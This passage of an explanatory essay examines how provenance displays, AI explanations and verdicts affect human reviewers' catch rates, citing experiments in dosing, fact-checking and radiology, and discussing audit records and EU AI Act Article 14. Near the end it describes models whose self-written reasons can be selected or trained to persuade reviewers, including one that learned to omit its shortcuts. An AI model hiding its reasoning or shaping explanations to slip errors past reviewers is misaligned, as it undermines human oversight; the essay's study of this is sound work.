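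Pooling the groups in pairs shows each feature's effect more clearly. When participants saw the component verdicts, they followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Both changes were significant, but the 2.2-point rise in accuracy was not. When participants saw explanations, they followed right advice more often by a similar amount, and accuracy rose by 2.9 points, which just passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test. They also overrode wrong advice about 2 points less often, which could be chance.

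Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on following right advice and on following wrong advice, so we can't conclude that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad while component verdicts did not.

The explanations are closer to a trigger display than the component verdicts are. Each explanation of a component verdict had to draw on either the car's visible condition or its specifications, and participants could see both. But the model was given the same advertisement, so the facts it cited were probably true in most cases. Its errors would then mostly have resembled the amiodarone case, in which the trigger is true and relevant but the conclusion is wrong, so checking the facts would not have exposed them.

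#### Why the researchers made agreement uninformative

The researchers chose 64 car advertisements so that the photo and specification verdicts agreed for half the cars and disagreed for the other half. They also made sure that the overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars in each half. Each participant saw eight cars from each half.

In ordinary use, an AI may well be more accurate when its components agree. If people then followed it more when they saw agreement, an experimenter couldn't tell whether they were using a good clue or simply found agreement persuasive. In this experiment, agreement contained no information about whether the overall verdict was right, so a person who understood that would have ignored it. These were the results, combining displays with and without explanations:

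| | Component verdicts hidden | Component verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the component verdicts made people more willing to accept the advice when the verdicts agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but made almost no difference when the verdicts disagreed. The researchers had instead predicted that seeing disagreement would make people examine the car more closely.

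Participants may not have known how to interpret the disagreement. Nobody told them it might be a warning, and the explanations covered the photographs and the specifications separately without mentioning the conflict. The photo verdict also tended to favour the asking price, so a conflict with the specifications may not have seemed very meaningful. The researchers didn't record whether people looked at the component verdicts, but the extra acceptance when the verdicts agreed suggests that many did.

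Other experiments have found that people respond to disagreement, but not very selectively. In *Does More Advice Help?*, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not it was right. Mishra and colleagues also cite a study by Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) with several AI advisors, in which people relied too much on unanimous advice and hesitated when the advice differed widely.

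When people couldn't see the conflict, they also overrode wrong advice more often for cars with conflicting verdicts (46.2%) than for cars whose verdicts agreed (37.5%). The cars with conflicting verdicts may have looked more doubtful to begin with. But the researchers used only eight wrong verdicts of each kind, so a few unusual advertisements could explain the difference.

#### When agreement is informative

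The result would look better if agreement between the photo and specification verdicts were a sign of accuracy. Suppose each verdict is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on the right answer in 56.25% of cases (0.75 × 0.75) and on the wrong answer in 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25), so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. If the overall verdict is right half the time when they disagree, it is still right in 75% of all cases.

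If people behaved exactly as they did in the experiment, showing the component verdicts would now have these effects:

| | Component verdicts hidden | Component verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70% | 77% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 44% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| *d′* | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The display would help people distinguish right advice from wrong, because the advice would be right in most of the cases where they became readier to accept it. The gain in accuracy would be about twice as large as in the experiment. But people would still catch slightly fewer of the AI's errors, since they would become less careful when the verdicts agreed and no more careful when the verdicts disagreed.

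Buyers might do better with practice. Mishra and colleagues gave no feedback, so participants couldn't have learned whether disagreement predicted errors. If feedback showed that conflicting verdicts usually meant an error, buyers might learn to pay attention to them.

Assuming independent errors is generous, however, because both verdicts came from the same model, which may misjudge a make of car whether it is given the photographs or the specifications. If the model always made the same mistakes with both, agreement between the verdicts would add no information. People tend to trust such agreement too much, and Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants did so even after learning that only independent support should count.

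### Putting the trigger to use

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing component verdicts only when they disagree, so that seeing them agree wouldn't lead people to accept more wrong advice. I doubt this would work for long, because people would learn that the verdicts agree whenever they aren't shown. The researchers' other proposals are more promising. Designers could state how often the AI is wrong when its verdicts conflict, or explain the conflict, for example, "The car looks well kept, but its mileage is high for this price."

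Another option is to let people change the input and see how this affects the advice. Mishra and colleagues cite research by Furby and colleagues (2025) in which people could read the intermediate judgements an AI used to reach its answer. Seeing those judgements made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them more accurate. Their reliance improved only when they could correct the judgements. This resembles Gorry's original idea of showing experts the facts a program used so that they could correct them.

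On the ward, a nurse could mark the 06:40 result as another patient's, and the software would withdraw its suggestion. The nurse would not have to work out the right dose or dispute the software's pharmacology. But correcting inputs doesn't help with the bodybuilder or the patient on amiodarone, because their inputs are already correct.

For those patients, the display would have to include what the rule leaves out, for example "Based on creatinine alone. Muscle mass and other drugs not considered." A nurse who knows that the patient takes amiodarone might then ask a pharmacist before accepting 125 micrograms of digoxin. But nurses who see the same line under every proposal, dozens of times a day, may stop reading it. A better rule would check the patient's drug list and show the warning only when the patient takes a drug that interacts with digoxin.

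## What provenance does to the quality of human oversight

A provenance display can make reviewers more accurate on average and still lower their catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions they reject or correct. A nurse choosing a dose needs to be right as often as possible, but when a hospital asks a pharmacist to review the software's proposals and stop the bad ones, the catch rate is the most important measure.

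In this invented example, software makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Bare suggestions | With provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected (of 50) | 20 (40%) | 15 (30%) |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 950) | 285 (30%) | 190 (20%) |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 685 (68.5%) | 775 (77.5%) |
| Errors missed | 30 | 35 |

The display prevents 95 needless rejections but lets five more errors through. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, the reviewer's discrimination hardly changes (*d′* goes from 0.27 to 0.32), and the reviewer mainly becomes more willing to accept suggestions (*c* goes from −0.39 to −0.68). In the used-car experiment, accuracy also rose while participants overrode wrong advice less often, although the drop in overrides could have been due to chance.

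A reviewer who approved all 1,000 suggestions without reading them would be right 95% of the time but catch none of the 50 errors. When errors are rare, accuracy mostly measures how often a reviewer approves suggestions.

### Unequal costs and limited time

Whether the hospital should want this display depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing an error and *F* the cost of rejecting a right suggestion. The display adds five missed errors and removes 95 false rejections, so it is worth having only if

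5*M* < 95*F*

or *M* < 19*F*. If a false rejection costs a five-minute phone call to the prescriber, the display pays off only when a missed error costs less than 95 minutes of someone's time. A typing error in a letter probably costs less than that, and a digoxin overdose costs far more.

The break-even point also depends on how common errors are. If only five of the 1,000 suggestions were wrong and the reviewer's rejection rates stayed the same, the display would, on average, prevent 99.5 false rejections and let through 0.5 more errors. It would do more harm than good only if a missed error were more than 199 times as harmful as a false rejection.

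Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose the pharmacist has 500 minutes, enough to spend 30 seconds on each of 1,000 suggestions, and that any suggestion they don't reach goes through. A display that raises the catch rate from 40% to 80% but takes another 30 seconds to read leaves time for only 500 suggestions. Those contain about 25 errors, of which the pharmacist catches 20, the same number as before.

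A display that speeds up checking isn't necessarily better either. In Irons and colleagues' experiment on conservation articles, people checked answers fastest with a written explanation. But their speeds and rejection rates imply they caught about 17 errors an hour with the explanation, 17 with the full article and 27 with three relevant paragraphs.

### Fact-checkers with and without the AI's verdict

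In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested several displays on a real oversight task. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from its answers to real users, and trained fact-checkers had already determined which were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker also searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

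The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that agreed. But on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than a majority vote of workers.

Jain and colleagues compared displays on these 280 sentences, using ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output. The table shows three of the groups. The 45% follows from the other reported figures. The last two columns use the earlier formulas and count an answer that matches the AI's verdict as acceptance, even if the person never saw the verdict.

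| Shown to the worker | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The AI was wrong about roughly 111 of these sentences. At the rates in the table, workers would catch 68 of those errors on their own, 71 with the search evidence, and only 50 if they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The evidence mainly helped workers tell the AI's errors from its correct answers, while the reasoning and verdicts mainly made them more inclined to agree.

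The fall in the catch rate was significant (*p* < 0.001). The small rise with search evidence was not, so in this experiment the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the last two rows.

Verdicts with a confidence score but no reasoning also lowered the catch rate (*p* = 0.042). Another group saw two complete AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". These had no significant effect, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored them because they were so long.

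The researchers had tried to prevent overreliance by telling workers that the AI made mistakes, putting a warning above its output and labelling each verdict as possibly incorrect. In a further test, they doubled the pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their answers right. This bonus raised unassisted workers' accuracy on items the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted workers offered the same bonus. Bonuses had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because anyone who traced a wrong path could see it cross a wall. A fact-checker who tries harder may still not find the flaw in a plausible argument.

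The results changed with practice. In a later round with workers from the same pool, unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, search evidence no longer helped, and the full display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate than working alone. A display that a hospital tested on new reviewers could therefore be reducing their accuracy a year later.

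Jain and colleagues also combined people and AI by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and using the majority vote of workers with search evidence on the other 280 sentences. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences where it was confident, and because no person reviewed those sentences, no display could have helped anyone catch the errors.

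### A larger test on safety tasks

A follow-up study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a pattern even closer to the invented reviewer's. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. One display offered three possible answers, each with a short reason. The other split the task into parts and filled in the parts where the model was confident. The study combined three people's answers by vote.

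| | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers with reasons | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Task split into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

In each cell, the first figure is for people working alone and the second is for people with the display. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. On unsafe detailed plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the three answers and to 84.9% with the split task, so they missed about 188 or 151 of every 1,000 unsafe plans instead of 103. Their accuracy on safe plans rose.

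Offering alternatives did not help people avoid the model's mistakes. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. Picking one of the three at random would have done better. The answers appeared in random order without the model's ranking, so people could not have been following it. Perhaps the reason given for the wrong answer was more convincing, or the answer the model ranked first also seemed plausible to people.

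These comparisons are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Shi and colleagues describe them as observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change. Both displays mixed reasons with suggested answers. "When the AI was wrong" refers to the model's answer in a separate test, which may differ from the advice people saw. On some questions, the tested model could search the web but the assistant could not.

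### Clinicians shown a biased model

An error should be easiest to catch when the display reveals it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 US clinicians. Each clinician saw up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Six of the cases came with an AI's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

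Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces a heat map from a biased model. The map highlights signs of age, such as bone density, and areas outside the lungs. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to reject the prediction.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
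|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These are changes from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. With the biased model, accuracy was about 2.3 points higher when clinicians saw heat maps, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left accuracy about four points lower than without AI.

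Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. When the explanation is a patch of colour over the ribs, the clinician has to work out that the model has used age as a shortcut. A line such as "Main factor: patient is over 80" might have shown this more clearly, but the experiment didn't test such a line.

Heat maps have also added little when the AI was sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the second gain was not significant.

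### What average performance leaves out

Most research on people working with AI measures average performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

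People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

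An overseer who is worse than the AI at its task will therefore usually lower average accuracy. An organisation might still want one because some errors are very serious, or because it doesn't trust the AI to behave the same way when nobody is checking. It would need to know how many of the serious errors the overseer catches, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a similar pattern across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

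This time, experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). That is encouraging, but explanations could also produce this result simply by persuading people to follow an AI that outperformed them. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Many suggestions and few errors

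When errors are rare, careful review feels pointless. In the invented example, the reviewer rejects 305 bare suggestions, of which only 20 are wrong. If the software improved until only five in 1,000 suggestions were wrong, the same reviewer would reject about 300 to catch two errors. A reviewer who learned the outcomes would see that nearly all their objections were mistaken, and would sensibly object less. Reviewers also have little reason to read a provenance display closely after it has looked fine several hundred times in a row.

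Rare errors also make it hard to find out whether review works. To estimate a catch rate of 40% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs to see how its reviewers handled about 92 wrong suggestions. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, it has to follow up about 1,840 suggestions, and if 0.5% are wrong, about 18,400. Someone also has to establish independently which suggestions were wrong.

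The hospital could instead plant known errors among the real suggestions and count how many the reviewers catch. It would need a reliable way to withdraw every planted dose before it reached a patient. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers might catch a tenfold overdose but miss the interaction with amiodarone.

Another approach is to focus reviewers on the suggestions most likely to be wrong. This worked for the DeepMind fact-checkers, but it seems hard to repeat. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. In Shi and colleagues' tests the share was 12.7%, so people had more to contribute. Yet across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even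 the best rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

A reviewer who sees only doubtful cases also learns nothing about the confident ones. Sending them a random sample of confident suggestions would at least show how often the AI is confidently wrong.

### When the system writes its own provenance

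A language model that writes the reasons for its own suggestion has an advantage over its reviewer, much like a company that chooses which receipts its auditor sees. Selecting the most convincing reasons can mislead the reviewer even without any intent to deceive. Suppose each draft of an argument for a wrong answer has a 30% chance of convincing a given reviewer, independently of the others. If a developer's software generates ten drafts and keeps the most convincing, the chance that at least one would convince the reviewer is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Real drafts would share many flaws, so the true figure would be lower, but selection would still favour the wrong answers that are hardest to catch.

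Something like this happened in the DeepMind experiment. The software took the runs that agreed with the AI's majority verdict and displayed the one that scored highest on a model of human preferences, which was based on human raters' side-by-side comparisons of outputs. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether this made the wrong verdicts more persuasive, but a developer who selects explanations by how much people like them should expect it to.

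Training can have the same effect as selection. If a model is rewarded for reviewers' approval, it can learn to leave out whatever makes them object. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, by Dragan and Popa, describes a similar effect in a training run where Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which led the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

Provenance is more reliable for a reviewer when the model can't alter it. In the DeepMind experiment, a program rejected any output whose quotations did not match the search results word for word. Workers could be sure that each quotation was real, although the AI had still selected which ones to show. On the ward, the record system could display the creatinine result and sample time directly from the laboratory, so that the dosing model could not misreport them.

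Even then, a model can mislead by omission. It might accurately quote a guideline's standard dose but omit the next sentence, which is about amiodarone. The pharmacist could guard against this by opening the whole page or running a separate search for reasons the dose might be wrong. A second model could do that search, but it would make mistakes too, as PaperTrail did when it overlooked claims.

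### Records for later audit

Provenance can be valuable even if it never helps a reviewer while they are judging a suggestion. Suppose the laboratory discovers on Thursday that it swapped two patients' samples on Monday. If the hospital recorded the trigger for each suggestion, it can find every dose that depended on those samples and correct the ones still in use. Without the record, it would have to recheck every digoxin patient.

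Records also help people find missed errors with fewer checks. The invented reviewer who saw provenance approved 795 suggestions, 35 of them wrong. Suppose one guideline later turns out to have been out of date, and 72 of the approved suggestions relied on it, including 12 of the wrong ones. Checking those 72 would uncover 12 errors, while checking 72 randomly chosen approved suggestions would uncover about three.

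The dosing model's name is useful here, even though it doesn't help a nurse tell a good proposal from a bad one. If version 4.2 turns out to have mishandled very old patients, reviewers can use the name and version number to find the proposals that need another look.

An audit record has different requirements from a reviewer's display. It can be long, since a specialist may have days to read it and software can search it. But it has to be faithful, because a plausible reason that the model never used would lead investigators to the wrong cause. Automatic logs of which documents the software retrieved, which results it read and which version ran are safer than the model's own account, although they show only what was available to the model, not how much each item influenced it.

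The hospital doesn't have to show the pharmacist everything it records. It could show the laboratory result and the guideline, and store the model's reasoning for investigators. That would avoid the fall in the catch rate that the DeepMind researchers found with reasoning and verdicts, and still keep the full record for a later audit. But because an audit comes after the decision, it can prevent the next overdose, and perhaps shorten this one, but can't replace a reviewer where a single error does irreversible harm.

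### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats record-keeping and human oversight as separate duties. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys' summary of proposed changes to the Act, lists the first under Article 12 and the second under Article 14. Both duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

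The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

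- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button

None of this applies yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

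The duty concerning automation bias is closest to the evidence on provenance, but being aware of the bias may not help much on its own. The DeepMind workers had read repeated warnings that the AI could be wrong, and many still followed its wrong verdicts. Since every assisted group received warnings, the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without them. But it does show that a provider could make reviewers aware of the problem and still give them a display that makes them catch fewer of the AI's errors.

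*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, criticises the provision on similar grounds. It argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A hospital can undo the benefit of a well-designed display by allowing its pharmacist only ten seconds per proposal. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate. An interpretation tool, a warning and an override button might appear to satisfy it even if nobody had measured how many errors reviewers catch with them.

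For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law for policing, migration, border control or asylum. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of wrong matches, and either can block a match, together they catch 64% (1 − 0.6²). At the rates in the earlier example, they also reject 51% of correct matches, compared with 30% for one reviewer. But if both see the same persuasive reason for a wrong match, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the second reviewer will catch far fewer of the errors the first one missed.
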